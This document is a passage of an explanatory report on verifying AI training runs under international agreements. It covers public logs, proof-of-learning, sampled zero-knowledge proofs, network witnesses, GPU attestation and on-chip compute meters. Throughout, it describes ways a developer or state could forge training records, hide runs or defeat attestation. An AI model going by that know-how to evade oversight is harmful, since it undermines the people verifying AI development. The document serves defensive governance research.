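Bugs in the checking software can undo these protections. In July 2026 INCIBE's *CVE-2026-49834* (2026) reported a flaw in a program that checks software signatures against public logs. Users could require entries from several logs, but the program did not check that the entries came from different ones. An attacker who controlled a single log could therefore satisfy the requirement. The developers have since fixed the flaw.

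### Logs for models and datasets

AI developers can already sign model files with Sigstore, a free software-signing service that records signatures in a public log called Rekor. Someone who downloads a signed open-weight model can then check that the file matches the one its developer published. The signature covers only the finished file, so it provides no evidence of how the developer trained the model.

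*AIBoMGen* (Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues, 2026) presents a training platform that writes a bill of materials for each model, listing what went into it. Users upload a dataset, a model and settings but can't run their own code. The platform trains the model in a sealed container, hashes the inputs and outputs, and signs the list. In tests on a single machine with a consumer graphics card, making the list took about 0.4 seconds, for training runs lasting between 13 seconds and almost four minutes. The researchers report that the platform reliably detected later changes to the files.

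The prototype is a long way from handling a frontier run. It supports only simple classification and regression tasks, and it can't detect harmful contents in a well-formed dataset. The platform also holds the single key that signs everything, so a dishonest platform could sign two different lists for the same model, and users would have no way to notice. A public log would address that, but Vandendriessche and colleagues leave it to future work. They also describe an earlier project, Atlas, that records training steps in a public log, using processors with a protected area for sensitive code.

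Other researchers want developers to log their datasets before training. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) describes a scheme that uses a Merkle root for the dataset and a chain of hashes for the training steps. The paper says that the scheme protects the records but does not prove that the training followed them. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) suggests research into closing that gap with public proofs that every training step used only data from the committed set. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) also separates records from proofs. Its provenance records establish which datasets the developer was allowed to use, and its proofs establish which batches the developer used.

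However, hashes are a poor tool for finding banned data. An inspector might hash a banned document and look for a match among the leaves. The developer can prevent a match by adding one space to the document, which changes the hash completely but not what the model learns. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* therefore suggests that hashing may suit items with one exact form, such as metadata and training times, better than text.

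Apple already uses a public log, though for running models and not for training them. Its Private Cloud Compute, announced in 2024, handles AI requests that are too large for an iPhone. Apple publishes a hash of each version of the server software in an append-only log, and the phone sends its data only to servers that can prove they are running a version from the log. To spy on one customer with special software, Apple would have to publish that software's hash for everyone to see. The proof comes from the server's hardware, so the user has to trust the hardware too.

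### A faithful log of false statements

None of these logs shows whether an entry is true. This is Allen and colleagues' main objection to putting AI records on blockchains, which offer "integrity of claims, not verification of their truth". They give the example of a camera that signs every photograph it takes. If someone photographs an AI-generated picture on a good screen, the camera will validly sign the result as a real photograph, and recording that signature on a blockchain makes the deception permanent. Similarly, a developer can log hourly records of an invented training run. Transparency.dev's *Transparency Logs* warns that people often check the log operator's behavior but forget that someone also has to check the entries.

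A permanent record can also be used against a developer that lies. Suppose the developer logs a total of 8.5 × 10^24 operations in 2026, and in 2029 a former employee leaks electricity bills that point to a higher figure. The developer can't claim that it reported the higher figure all along, or that the inspectors misread a draft, because they have its signed and dated statement. The Fina certificates were equally easy to attribute to their issuer after 18 months. Syta and colleagues argue that public exposure deters attackers even when the cosigners check almost nothing, because an attacker can't know who will look at the entry later.

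How well a public log works depends on what the developer has to record in it. If the entry is only a hash, the developer can say in 2029 that it has lost the original file, and inspectors can't recover the contents from the hash. An agreement could prevent this by requiring the main figures in plain text and treating a lost file as a violation. The delay before a lie is exposed is harder to address. A company that expects to be in business in 2029 has reason to worry about what might leak by then, but a state that expects a secret model to give it a decisive lead within a year does not.

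### What the timing of entries reveals

A log also reveals information to people the developer never meant to inform, as certificate logs have for years. Anyone can look up every hostname ever certified under a company's domain, with the dates when it first and last appeared, and ctlogs.dev sells this as a service. The certificate for a fraudulent copy of a website typically appears in a log before the site goes live, so fraud investigators use the logs as an early warning, as *Building certgrep.sh* (Brigjaj, 2026) describes.

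A rival could read a training log in the same way, even if every entry were a hash. A new sequence of hourly entries means a run has started. A gap of nine hours suggests a crash, and a sequence that stops after 12 days was probably a failed experiment. If the rival knows from satellite images roughly how many chips the site has, it can multiply that number by the hours logged to estimate the run's compute. Competitors aren't entitled to that figure, though the verifier may be. Spies can also learn from the last entry when there is a finished model to steal.

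The developer can hide most of this by submitting one entry of fixed size every hour from each data centre (8,760 a year), whether or not anything is training there. Each entry contains a Merkle root that covers that hour's activity, plus a random string to prevent guessing. Readers then learn only that the data centre exists and when it had an outage. However, readers can no longer count runs, so inspectors have to ask the developer to open entries. Submitting one entry a day would hide outages better but give the developer up to 24 hours to rewrite its records.

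Inspectors leak information as well. If they ask the operator for a proof about hour 1,000, the operator learns which hour they suspect and may warn the developer. They can avoid this by downloading all the leaves and computing the proofs themselves. The leaves for a million entries take up only 32 megabytes.

The parties could also restrict access to the log to themselves. This would hide the timing from competitors, but the rival state would still see it as the verifier. It would also exclude outside readers, who noticed the Fina certificates when Cloudflare had not.

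## How can a committed record be tied to computation that really happened?

A public log can hold a developer to one record of a training run, even if that run never took place. To test the record, a verifier can make the developer reproduce parts of the run. The developer first commits to a detailed record, including the checkpoints and the data used between them. The verifier then picks parts at random, and someone redoes the computation for those parts and compares the results with the committed ones.

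A checkpoint, the next batches of data and the training settings together determine the next checkpoint almost exactly. A verifier can therefore test any stretch of a run by recomputing it from its starting checkpoint and comparing the result with the recorded one, without repeating the earlier training. An invented checkpoint won't match. But someone has to handle the secret data and parameters during the test, and the proposals differ mainly in whom or what they trust to do that.

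### Proof-of-learning

In *Proof-of-Learning*, Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021) designed such a test for a commercial dispute. Suppose two companies claim to have trained the same model, and one stole it. The real trainer should have a training history that the thief lacks. The trainer saves the parameters every k steps, along with the settings, a list of the data used in each step and hashes of those data. It then encrypts the record for the verifier and signs it. It can also timestamp the record or publish it in a public ledger, so that nobody else can claim to have had it first.

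The verifier first tests whether the initial parameters look like random draws from the declared distribution. If training began from an existing model, the trainer needs a proof for that model too. The verifier then measures the distance between neighbouring checkpoints and reruns the training between those that are furthest apart in each pass through the data. Genuine training usually changes the parameters in small steps, so a forger who skips most of the work tends to leave large jumps between checkpoints.

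Jia and colleagues assume an "honest and trusted verifier" who may see the parameters and the data. They also assume that a forger wants to do less computing than the real trainer did. Researchers later found ways to forge records that early versions of the scheme accepted.

### Logged snapshots and inspected chips

In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) adapted the idea to treaties. Treaties pose a harder problem, because a state hiding a forbidden run can work from the true record and might be willing to spend twice the run's cost on a convincing false one.

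In Shavit's scheme, each chip's built-in software pauses the chip at random moments, about once every ten days, copies the model parameters in its memory and stores a hash of the copy. The timing is random because a prover that knew it in advance could swap in harmless parameters just beforehand. Inspectors later examine a random sample of chips, read the stored hashes and look for signs of tampering. For every hash, the prover has to supply a training record that leads to the hashed parameters.

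A large model is spread over many chips, so each hash covers only a fragment of it. Shavit argues that one fragment is probably enough, because it contains millions of numbers that depend on the data and settings of the whole run. It would be very hard to find a different, legitimate run that produces the same fragment.

The prover at first reveals only hashes of its training records. To check the records, both sides use a "trusted cluster", a small group of isolated machines that neither side believes the other has compromised. The prover loads the real data onto the cluster, which reruns sampled segments of the training. The verifier learns only whether the record is genuine and follows the rules.

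The scheme therefore relies on the cluster, a registry of who owns each chip, and a chipmaker that approves only software with the logging function. The software also can't reliably distinguish training from other heavy computing, such as climate modelling. Until someone solves that problem, Shavit would exempt some chips, and the scheme would cover only the chips that the prover agrees to have monitored.

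### Proof-of-training-data

A government that reran every training run in full would have to spend as much on computing as all the developers combined. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, looked for tests cheap enough to apply to every checkpoint. Their main test uses the fact that a model briefly memorises what it has just read. For a text d and a checkpoint W, they define

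memorisation(d, W) = average error on unseen text − error on d

For example, if the model's average error is 3.0 on unseen text and 2.8 on d, its memorisation of d is 0.2. In experiments with GPT-2 and Pythia, two families of small language models, memorisation of a text was highest at the checkpoint right after the model trained on it, and then faded. A verifier can look for this peak in a small sample of the declared texts. If the peak is missing, the trainer probably skipped those texts or invented the checkpoint.

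The trainer must also derive its starting parameters and data order from a random seed it commits to in advance. Otherwise it could choose them so that a false record ends at the right model. The tests can use as little as 1.3% of the compute of the original run, although a suspicious segment still needs a replay. Choi and colleagues do not claim that the tests are provably robust. A trainer that mixes undeclared texts in with the declared ones would still produce all the expected peaks.

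Their verifier sees the training data and the parameters, and the developer trusts it to keep them secret. Rival states would not accept that, and they may not be able to agree on a trusted cluster either. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* proposes that each side bring its own simple checking device to an isolated room at the prover's site. The device gives the inputs of a sampled computation to an ordinary AI chip but withholds the prover's claimed result, so a compromised chip can't simply return the expected answer. The two devices compare verdicts before anything leaves the room. If the prover can't produce the data behind a hash, it fails the challenge outright. If a replay gives the wrong result, an investigation follows.

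### How many checks are enough?

If a share p of the records is false and the verifier checks n of them at random, the chance of finding at least one false record is

1 − (1 − p)^n

When 1% of the records are false, 300 checks have about a 95% chance of finding at least one of them. The same 300 checks work almost as well for a run of 10 million steps as for one of 100,000. If a 10% chance of detection is enough to deter a state that would have to falsify 1% of its records, only 11 checks are needed.

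The same arithmetic applies to inspecting chips. Suppose 1% of a state's chips took part in a forbidden run and each holds a hash from it. Inspecting 300 chips finds one of them with 95% probability, whether the state owns 100,000 chips or 10 million.

But a run of a given size takes up a smaller share of a larger fleet. A run that needs 1,000 chips uses 1% of a fleet of 100,000 but only 0.1% of a fleet of a million, so inspectors need about 3,000 samples instead of 300. Shavit calculated how many inspections it would take to have a 90% chance of catching a run of about 10^25 operations within 30 days of its end. An owner of 1,000 Nvidia H100 chips would face about 7 inspections a year, an owner of 100,000 about 770, and an owner of 10 million about 77,000. In each case, that is a little under 1% of the chips. For a run of about 10^26 operations, the owner of 100,000 chips would face only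 60. These figures apply to runs at least twice the legal limit, because a hash recorded before a run passes the limit isn't evidence of a violation.

Several companies could each contribute a few chips to the same run, so Shavit also considered treating the whole world as one owner. With 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, catching a run of 10^25 operations would take about 232,000 chip inspections a year. If each inspector checked 1,000 chips a year, this would require 232 inspectors. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, had 280 in 2021.

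Sampling is much weaker against rare violations. If a trainer falsifies one step out of 100,000, 300 checks have only a 0.3% chance of finding it. This is tolerable for a limit on compute, since hiding a large amount of computing requires many false steps. It is a bigger problem for claims about data, where a few dangerous texts might matter. Choi and colleagues accept that any practical check will almost certainly miss a difference of a few data points.

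### Why an honest replay can fail

Replaying a step on the same data doesn't always give the same numbers, because computers round as they go. In the common 32-bit format, 100,000,001 rounds to 100,000,000. As a result,

(100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 = 0

(100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 = 1

An AI chip splits long sums among thousands of parallel processes and may add the partial results in whatever order they finish. That order varies from run to run, so the results can differ slightly, and each step passes these differences on to the next.

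Jia and colleagues accept a replay that ends within a set distance of the committed checkpoint. The verifier has to calibrate this distance for the hardware, model and settings. If it is too small, honest trainers fail the check, and if it is too large, a dishonest trainer can alter its record and still pass.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues want to avoid tolerances by making training repeat exactly, down to the last bit. When they did this with a 7-billion-parameter Llama model on eight H100 chips, training slowed by 1.6% with texts of 2,048 tokens, 3.9% with 4,096 and 8.2% with 8,192. Some frontier runs would slow down more because they split each layer of the model among the chips in a server, and the available settings for making that process repeat exactly cut the speed of communication between the chips by 64% to 89%. The researchers propose writing special software to recover the lost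 speed.

Exact arithmetic doesn't prevent hardware faults. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite estimates that an AI chip silently produces a wrong result about once in 10,000 to 100,000 hours. A run the size of Llama 3.1 takes roughly 10 million chip-hours, so it would contain 100 to 1,000 such errors. If the run has 100,000 steps, up to 1% of them would be wrong through no fault of the trainer. A verifier that fully replayed 300 steps might then find three hardware errors, about as many failures as if the trainer had falsified 1% of the steps. Telling the two cases apart statistically is still an open problem.

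### Training Witnesses

*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, September 2026) describes a system for machine-learning researchers, who often can't afford to reproduce each other's results. Liu and Sharma ran it on language models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters.

For every training step, the system records hashes of the data and of the optimiser state (the running averages that guide each update), along with a short fingerprint of the parameters before and after the step. It makes the fingerprint by multiplying each table of parameters by a fixed random matrix, which gives a much smaller table, and hashing the result. A change to only a few parameters will almost certainly alter the fingerprint. A cheater can keep the fingerprint the same only by changing many parameters at once, which a spot check is likely to detect.

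After recording a training step, the system derives a random number from the record to decide whether to replay that step. It replays about 1% of steps on the trainer's own hardware while training continues, so the trainer doesn't have to save a full checkpoint at every step. The system signs each entry with a new key and links the entries in a hash chain.

In the main tests, the system made training take at most 19% longer and use at most 11% more memory. These tests used two GPUs, and the system did much of its extra work while the GPUs were exchanging data, so the overhead could be higher in other set-ups. The system detected almost every case in which Liu and Sharma had substituted, added or removed enough data to poison a model. Choi and colleagues' memorisation test did not reliably detect added data.

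The main weakness is the program that signs the record, because it runs on the trainer's machine. Liu and Sharma obfuscate the program, scrambling its code to make it hard to understand or change. They assume that the trainer can't forge its behaviour, extract its code or modify it without spoiling the record. This assumption may be reasonable for academics competing on a leaderboard, but a state could study the program for months on its own hardware. If it extracted the secret keys, it could sign a record of a run that never happened. Liu and Sharma mention a slower alternative that replaces the obfuscated program with a mathematical proof.

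### Zero-knowledge proofs of sampled steps

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues base their whole design on zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a computation on secret data gave the claimed result without revealing the data. To produce one, a program called a zero-knowledge virtual machine (zkVM) turns the computation into a long list of small equations. The proof shows that the trainer knows numbers that satisfy all of them.

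Such proofs used to be too slow for training. One of the fastest earlier systems takes up to 15 minutes to prove a single pass of text through a 13-billion-parameter model, and one estimate was that proving a training run would cost about 500,000 times as much as the run. Earlier systems also converted the model to whole-number arithmetic, so they proved a slightly different computation from the one the chips had done. In the new design, the trainer's chips train the model as usual, and the zkVM checks only samples of the work, following the chips' rounding rules.

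An audited run would go as follows:

1. Before training, the trainer publishes its commitment to the specification, the dataset and the starting parameters. The auditor publishes a commitment to a secret random seed.
2. The auditor picks random examples from the committed dataset. The trainer performs one training step on them and proves that it followed the specification. The researchers call this the genesis proof.
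3. At every later step, the trainer computes Merkle roots for six tables of intermediate results in each layer of the model and adds them to a public hash chain.
4. When training ends, the auditor signs the last link of the chain, which freezes the record. Only then does it reveal the seed, which determines the steps, layers and numbers that the trainer must prove.
5. For each sampled step, the trainer loads the stored parameters, reruns the step on its own chips and passes the results to the zkVM. The zkVM checks that they match the published roots, recomputes the sampled numbers and produces a proof of about 200 kilobytes.

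The auditor can check the proof on a laptop in milliseconds and never sees the model or the data. It doesn't need its own AI chips or a cluster that both sides trust.

The order of events prevents the auditor from changing its seed after seeing the record, and the trainer from changing the record after seeing the seed. However, everyone who relies on the audit has to trust the auditor to keep the seed secret, because a trainer who learned it during training would know which steps were safe to falsify. For audits of shorter stretches, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues would also allow the seed to come from a public randomness beacon. The auditor would then have no secret to leak, as long as nobody could predict the beacon.

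Sampling also reduces the computation needed to prove a full step by a factor of roughly 100,000, compared with checking every number. A single matrix multiplication in a model the size of Llama 3.1 can produce about 34 million numbers, of which the zkVM recomputes 4,605 chosen at random. If 1% of the 34 million are wrong, the chance that the sample contains none of the errors is about 10^−20.

The trainer can also commit to a compute limit before it starts, such as 10^25 operations. Each proof then includes a running total and fails if that total passes the limit. A trainer might try to evade this by training on more data than it declared. If it uses twice as much, about half of its steps contain undeclared data, and seven random checks have a 99% chance of catching one. With 10% extra data, the auditor needs 49 checks for the same chance.

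### What the proofs would cost

For a $100 million run of this size, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate a total overhead of 2% to 10%. Exact arithmetic accounts for 1.6% to 8.2%, and computing the Merkle roots for another 0.5% to 1.5%. The arithmetic estimate comes from the test on eight chips with a much smaller model, and the Merkle root estimate is partly a target for software that nobody has optimised yet.

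The proofs themselves add little to the cost. On 1,024 GPUs, proving one operation would take about 20 seconds and cost $12, and proving a full step would take about seven hours and cost $14,000. The researchers suggest 10,000 of the small proofs, 10 of the full ones and several hundred of intermediate size, at a total cost of about $326,000. On their own, ten full-step proofs would have only a 10% chance of catching a trainer that had falsified 1% of its steps. The small proofs raise that chance, but each examines a single operation, so they work best when the cheating affects much of a step. Proving 300 full steps would cost about $4.2 million. Enforcing a compute limit is much cheaper, at $15,000 to $25,000, because a larger model or dataset leaves traces in many places.

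Storage limits how far back an auditor can look. Keeping the parameters from the last 100 steps takes 81,000 gigabytes. An auditor could sample the whole run after it ends only if the trainer kept every step or could recreate it exactly from saved checkpoints. The auditor could instead divide the run into short windows, each with its own seed, and audit each window before the trainer deletes its data. If the trainer couldn't produce a sampled step in time, the auditor would count that as a violation and not draw another sample.

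### What remains unsolved

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimated in June 2026 that a deployable proof of concept would take about 36 months. They expect special verification chips to take six to ten years. Their schedule depends on progress on 13 open problems, three of which they consider critical.

The riskiest problem is proving the backward half of a training step, in which the chips work out how to correct each parameter. Nobody has produced a zero-knowledge proof of this for a full language model in the chips' own arithmetic. The researchers' first goal is to do so for a model of one million parameters, about 400,000 times smaller than Llama 3.1. If such a proof turns out to be impossible, they would have to redesign the protocol. The second critical problem is the attention calculation, which relates the words of a text to one another. Exact versions of its backward pass are 23%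 to 82% slower than normal ones, and the goal is a slowdown of less than 5%. The third is matching the numbers in the trainer's record to the traffic on the network cables.

The design also covers only the initial training of dense models, which use all their parameters for every token. Many frontier models use only some of their parameters for each token, and after initial training they learn from their own answers through reinforcement learning. Frontier training runs also increasingly span several data centres. The researchers believe they can extend the design to all three cases, but they list each extension as an open problem. The first version may cover only part of how developers train their best models by the time it is ready.

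### Why the trainer's proofs need an outside witness

Even perfect proofs would cover only the computation in the record. The genesis proof helps with timing because the trainer learns which examples to use in the first step only after committing to its plan. If the rest of the run builds on that step, the trainer can't pass off last year's run as new. But it could still do the declared run in another building, or do it on a third of its chips and use the rest to train a forbidden model. In either case, every Merkle root would be correct and every sampled step would pass.

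If the trainer produces all the commitments, the record can be consistent without describing what the cluster did. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues call the work in such a record "phantom computations". To prevent this, they add a device outside the trainer's control that hashes the traffic between the servers.

The paper's example is a network of two layers, each on its own server. The first server computes its layer and sends the results to the second. The trainer publishes a Merkle root of those results, while the device on the cable computes its own root of the message. If the auditor later picks one of the numbers, the trainer must prove that the same number appears under both roots. Training is exactly repeatable in this design, so the trainer can reconstruct the message when it replays the step. A record of a run that never used those cables would not match the device's hashes.

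The device also reveals work that the trainer left out of the record. Servers in a large cluster must exchange data at each training step, so the auditor can compare the number of exchanges with the number of recorded steps. If the device counted 120,000 exchanges and the record has 100,000 steps, the trainer has to explain the difference. No zero-knowledge proof could reveal the missing steps, because they have no entries to sample.

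The device monitors only traffic between servers, not between the chips inside one. It also has to remain trustworthy. The researchers leave open what happens if someone compromises it or it colludes with the trainer, who could then fake both the record and the evidence for it.

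## What does hardware attestation prove, and who vouches for the hardware?

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues put their witness on the network cable, but AI chips can also produce evidence about themselves. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines hardware attestation as signed evidence from a piece of hardware about its identity, configuration and operating state. A verifier could use that evidence to link a training record to particular chips.

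Chip makers developed attestation for AI chips mainly for cloud customers. Suppose a hospital wants to process patient records on a rented server without letting the cloud company read them. It can use a trusted execution environment, a protected part of the processor that hides its code and data even from someone who controls the operating system. Before sending any records, the hospital needs proof that the environment is genuine, and attestation provides it. The industry calls this confidential computing, and Nvidia has offered it on its AI chips (GPUs) since the H100.

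### One attestation from start to finish

Nertney (2023), in *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100*, gives Nvidia's own account of the process. Gu, Stephen and colleagues (2025), in *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified*, reconstructed it from the outside, at IBM Research and Ohio State University. It works roughly as follows:

1. During manufacture, Nvidia burns a private key into the chip's fuses, which nobody can rewrite. It keeps the matching public key and destroys all other copies of the private one.
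2. Nvidia certifies the public key. A chain of certificates connects it to Nvidia's root certificate, which Nvidia signs itself. The verifier uses its own copy of the root certificate, in case the server supplies a false one.
3. When the chip starts, permanent code inside it checks that Nvidia has signed the firmware (the chip's internal control software) and blocks anything else. The chip hashes its firmware and settings. It also derives a second key for signing reports and certifies it with the key in the fuses.
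4. The verifier sends a nonce. The chip returns a signed report with the nonce, the firmware and driver versions, and 64 measurement records, each containing a hash.
5. Nvidia's checking service verifies the signatures and compares the hashes with the reference values that Nvidia publishes for those versions.
6. The service also asks whether Nvidia has revoked any of the certificates. If everything is in order, it sends the verifier a signed result.

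Attestation has to cover the CPU as well as the GPU, because the CPU, an ordinary processor, controls the data going in and out of the GPU. According to Nvidia's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*, the service therefore checks the GPU's report together with measurements from an Intel or AMD CPU.

A chip can fail attestation even if no one has tampered with it. When some H100-generation chips developed memory faults, Nvidia repaired them by permanently switching off the faulty sections. The repair changed the chips' measurements, so Nvidia warned customers that older drivers might report a mismatch when nothing was wrong. A cloud customer can update the driver and try again, but an inspector who didn't know about the repair might accuse a state of tampering.

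### Who has to be honest

The result depends on many people doing their jobs honestly and well:

| Party | What the verifier relies on it to do |
|---|---|
| Chip designer | Leave no hidden way around the start-up checks |
| Factory and key-loading site | Build the chip as designed and destroy spare copies of its private key |
| Holder of the root key | Certify only real chips |
| Firmware developers | Sign only firmware that does what they say it does |
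| Reference and revocation services | Publish the right hashes and promptly revoke certificates when keys leak |
| CPU maker | Do all of this for the processor that controls the GPU |
| Owner of the building | Leave the hardware alone |

Nvidia fills most of these roles for its own chips, while TSMC makes the silicon. If Nvidia certified a key that belonged to no chip, whoever held that key could sign reports for a machine that didn't exist.

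A verifier can avoid Nvidia's checking service but still needs information from Nvidia. Nertney explains that customers can check reports on machines with no internet connection, at the risk of using an outdated list of revoked certificates. Intel's local checker for Nvidia GPUs still gets its reference values and certificate status from Nvidia.

Outsiders also can't fully examine how the chip produces its report. Gu and colleagues found that only one component of the system, a piece of driver software, was open source. They ran experiments on that component and had to speculate about some of the rest. Nvidia identifies one part of the chip as the source of the report in its patents and a different part in one of its presentations.

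### What today's reports leave out

According to Nvidia, a successful check proves that the hardware is genuine and runs authentic Nvidia firmware. It also shows whether the chip is in protected mode. The check would expose a training record produced without a real machine, but a treaty inspector would need to know much more.

Even if all 16,384 chips in a cluster pass attestation, their reports don't show how much computing they did, because the reports contain no count of operations. The chips could do 10^25 operations in about seven days at peak speed, or sit idle for that time, and the reports would be the same. The H100 has internal counters that track its operations, which is some of the activity an inspector wants to measure. But according to *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025), Nvidia disables its performance counters in full protected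 mode because they could reveal what a customer's program is doing.

The reports also contain little information about the type of work. CPU measurements can identify the software that a server loaded at start-up, but Nvidia describes attestation as typically a one-time event at that point, so it doesn't track what the server does over the following weeks. The owner can also switch protected mode off and restart the chip. Verifying the chip's location requires a separate check.

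Linking the hardware to a particular training run would take additional software. In attested training, the developer runs the important parts of the training program inside a trusted execution environment, which then attests to the result. *Can Open Be Too Open?* (Zingg, Tramèr and colleagues, 2026) reports that researchers have shown this to be viable only for small models and for fine-tuning (further training of an existing model).

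Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, propose that chips sign a certificate for each job, confirming that a given model came from specific code and data. A limited open-source version exists. But a prover could do its forbidden work without requesting a certificate. To prevent that, the chip's start-up process would have to enforce certification of every job and prevent the owner from turning it off. The software would also have to recognise models and data that the prover had disguised.

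The size of frontier clusters is a further obstacle. An H100 server can place eight GPUs in one protected environment, but it does not encrypt the traffic between them. The newer Blackwell chips do. Nvidia says its latest platform, Vera Rubin, extends protection across a rack of 72 GPUs. A cluster of 16,384 chips would still need about 228 racks, and the verifier would have to combine their reports into evidence about one run.

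### Meters and guarantee processors

If chips counted their own operations and signed the totals, many false compute claims would be much harder to maintain. For example, a developer might do 3.8 × 10^25 operations on 16,384 chips but report only 8.5 × 10^24. The reported figure implies an average of about 5.2 × 10^20 operations per chip, but the signed totals would average about 2.3 × 10^21. Understating the chips' utilisation would no longer help, because the chips count operations directly.

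*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) compares three ways to build such a meter. The cheapest is to adapt the counters that chips already have. Ansari considers this the weakest option against a determined cheat, because the counters were designed for debugging and are accessible through firmware.

James Petrie, a researcher on hardware security, has proposed spreading thousands of small security blocks across the chip. Each block holds an allowance that shrinks as the chip works. When the allowance runs out, the block stops an essential part of the chip until it receives a new signed licence. An attacker would gain little by disabling a few blocks. Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would take up about 0.5% of the H100's 80 billion transistors, but Ansari doubts that 40,000 transistors leave enough room for protection against physical attacks.

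The most ambitious design is a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG. It places a separate "guarantee processor" between the AI chip and everything else, inside a secure enclosure. The processor monitors all instructions and data that enter or leave the chip. It can count operations without double-counting, hash the training data and sign a record of both. Breaking into the enclosure wipes its secrets and can permanently disable the chip.

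A FlexHEG could also support negative claims. If a chip's meter reads 2.3 × 10^21 operations and the declared run accounts for all of them, the chip wasn't used for a secret project, though the prover might still have undeclared chips.

Nobody has built either a FlexHEG or Petrie's security blocks and tested them against physical attack. A FlexHEG depends on a single processor, so one flaw could defeat the whole system. Passing all of a chip's data through that processor may also slow the chip down, and Ansari found no published study of how much. The FlexHEG researchers are confident that some version is feasible but expect that early ones may have to compromise on security.

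Few states would accept a meter that can stop their chips if the licence system allowed a rival to shut down their data centres. Baker and colleagues suggest a milder arrangement in which the prover issues its own licences, using a small set of chips whose communications the verifier monitors. The verifier would learn about every licence but couldn't block any.

### How close is any of this to working?

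Ansari sorted 20 mechanisms for monitoring, verification and enforcement by how ready they are. Some have different ratings for different versions. The table shows a selection:

| Rating | Meaning | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Currently deployable | Working systems or prototypes exist | On-site inspection, rough power monitoring |
| Near-term | Needs engineering but no fundamental research | Chip registries, attestation with today's commercial features |
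| Requires R&D | Plausible, but no working prototype | On-chip metering, FlexHEG claims, attestation that resists a hostile state |
| Speculative | An idea without a clear path to a product | Joint cryptographic approval of training runs |

Apart from on-site inspection, most of the mechanisms that Ansari considers central to a treaty are among the least mature. The ratings come from one researcher's reading of the published literature, so secret work may be further along. The review also describes protected mode as limited to single GPUs, a limit that Nvidia's newer chips no longer have. This change doesn't affect the ratings for metering and FlexHEGs, which no company sells.

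Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop on-chip mechanisms, and that enough of the new chips would be in use four years after that. If work had begun in April 2026, when Ansari published the review, the mechanisms would become widespread between late 2031 and early 2034.

That may be too late, because governments can most easily require new features in AI chips while only a few companies make them. Ansari roughly estimates that this advantage could fade by about 2032 (pessimistically) or 2036 (optimistically). Some of the work can start without a treaty, since cloud customers will pay for better attestation anyway, though they have less reason to pay for a meter that reports to a foreign government.

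### When the prover owns the building

Researchers with physical access to commercial secure hardware have broken its attestation. Baker and colleagues call the wider record of hardware security features "mixed at best", though they note that some products have improved. They cite Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in Intel and AMD confidential computing and root-of-trust products.

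Chip makers generally don't promise that their products will stop the most advanced physical attacks. Nvidia's 2023 paper listed "sophisticated physical attacks" as out of scope, and the 2025 update kept that wording. The products do protect against simpler physical attacks, such as eavesdropping on the connection between CPU and GPU.

This is a reasonable position for the cloud. The hospital worries about hackers and dishonest administrators. A large cloud company employs guards, has a reputation to protect, and would gain little by taking apart its own servers to read one customer's files.

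Under a treaty, the party with the strongest motive to cheat owns the servers, employs the guards and may have a national laboratory to help it. It can keep a chip for years and practise attacks on as many others as it likes. *AViD Workshop 2026*, an account of a meeting of over 100 researchers and engineers, concludes that attestations from inside a data centre controlled by such an adversary are "likely to be insufficient on their own". The report recommends adding measurements from outside the chips, along with enclosures that prevent physical attacks or at least record them.

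Fixing a hardware flaw could be extremely expensive. Companies can correct some firmware with an update, but they usually can't change chips they have already made. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Until the prover replaced its flawed chips, the verifier would have to discount the chips' reports or find other evidence.

### Tamper-evident or tamper-proof?

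Tamper-evident hardware only has to show lasting signs of an attack, like a broken seal on a medicine bottle, whereas tamper-proof hardware would have to withstand every attack. Ansari argues that tamper evidence is enough for a treaty and compares it to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which aims to detect diversion of nuclear material but cannot make it impossible.

How well hardware protections work depends on who is attacking. Companies trying to avoid paperwork will mostly look for software flaws, and existing protections can deal with many of those. Well-funded criminals might attack some chips physically. For both groups, the hardware only has to make cheating cost more than compliance. A state could defeat almost any protection on a single chip, but to hide a large training run it would have to repeat delicate laboratory work on thousands of chips, which Ansari considers economically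 implausible. That work would also leave thousands of damaged chips for inspectors to find by random sampling.

This reasoning works better for limits on large training runs than for other rules. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) point out that extracting a powerful model from the monitored system might require compromising only one device. A random inspection would probably miss that device, and the model would already have been extracted by the time anyone found it.

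Tamper evidence also works only if inspectors can reach the chips and know which ones to expect. Otherwise the prover could swap a damaged chip for an untouched one. A registry of every chip's identity would expose such a swap.

Ansari's greater worry about states is the supply chain. Someone who inserts a flaw during design, manufacture or packaging can compromise an entire production run without leaving a mark on any individual chip.

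### From the developer to the chip maker

The main objection to attestation is that it still requires trust. Zingg and colleagues write that attested training "only shifts the trust", typically from the developer to the CPU maker. That can be an improvement for a customer choosing a cloud service, since the CPU maker has no particular stake in one customer's data. It helps less between states, because the CPU maker is subject to a government that may have a stake in the result.

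If China wanted to verify a US training run on Nvidia chips, it would have to rely on certificates from an American company. The US government might be able to order that company to certify false keys or approve firmware that undercounts the compute used. The United States would face the same problem if a Chinese developer used chips from Huawei, which has worked on its own version of confidential computing.

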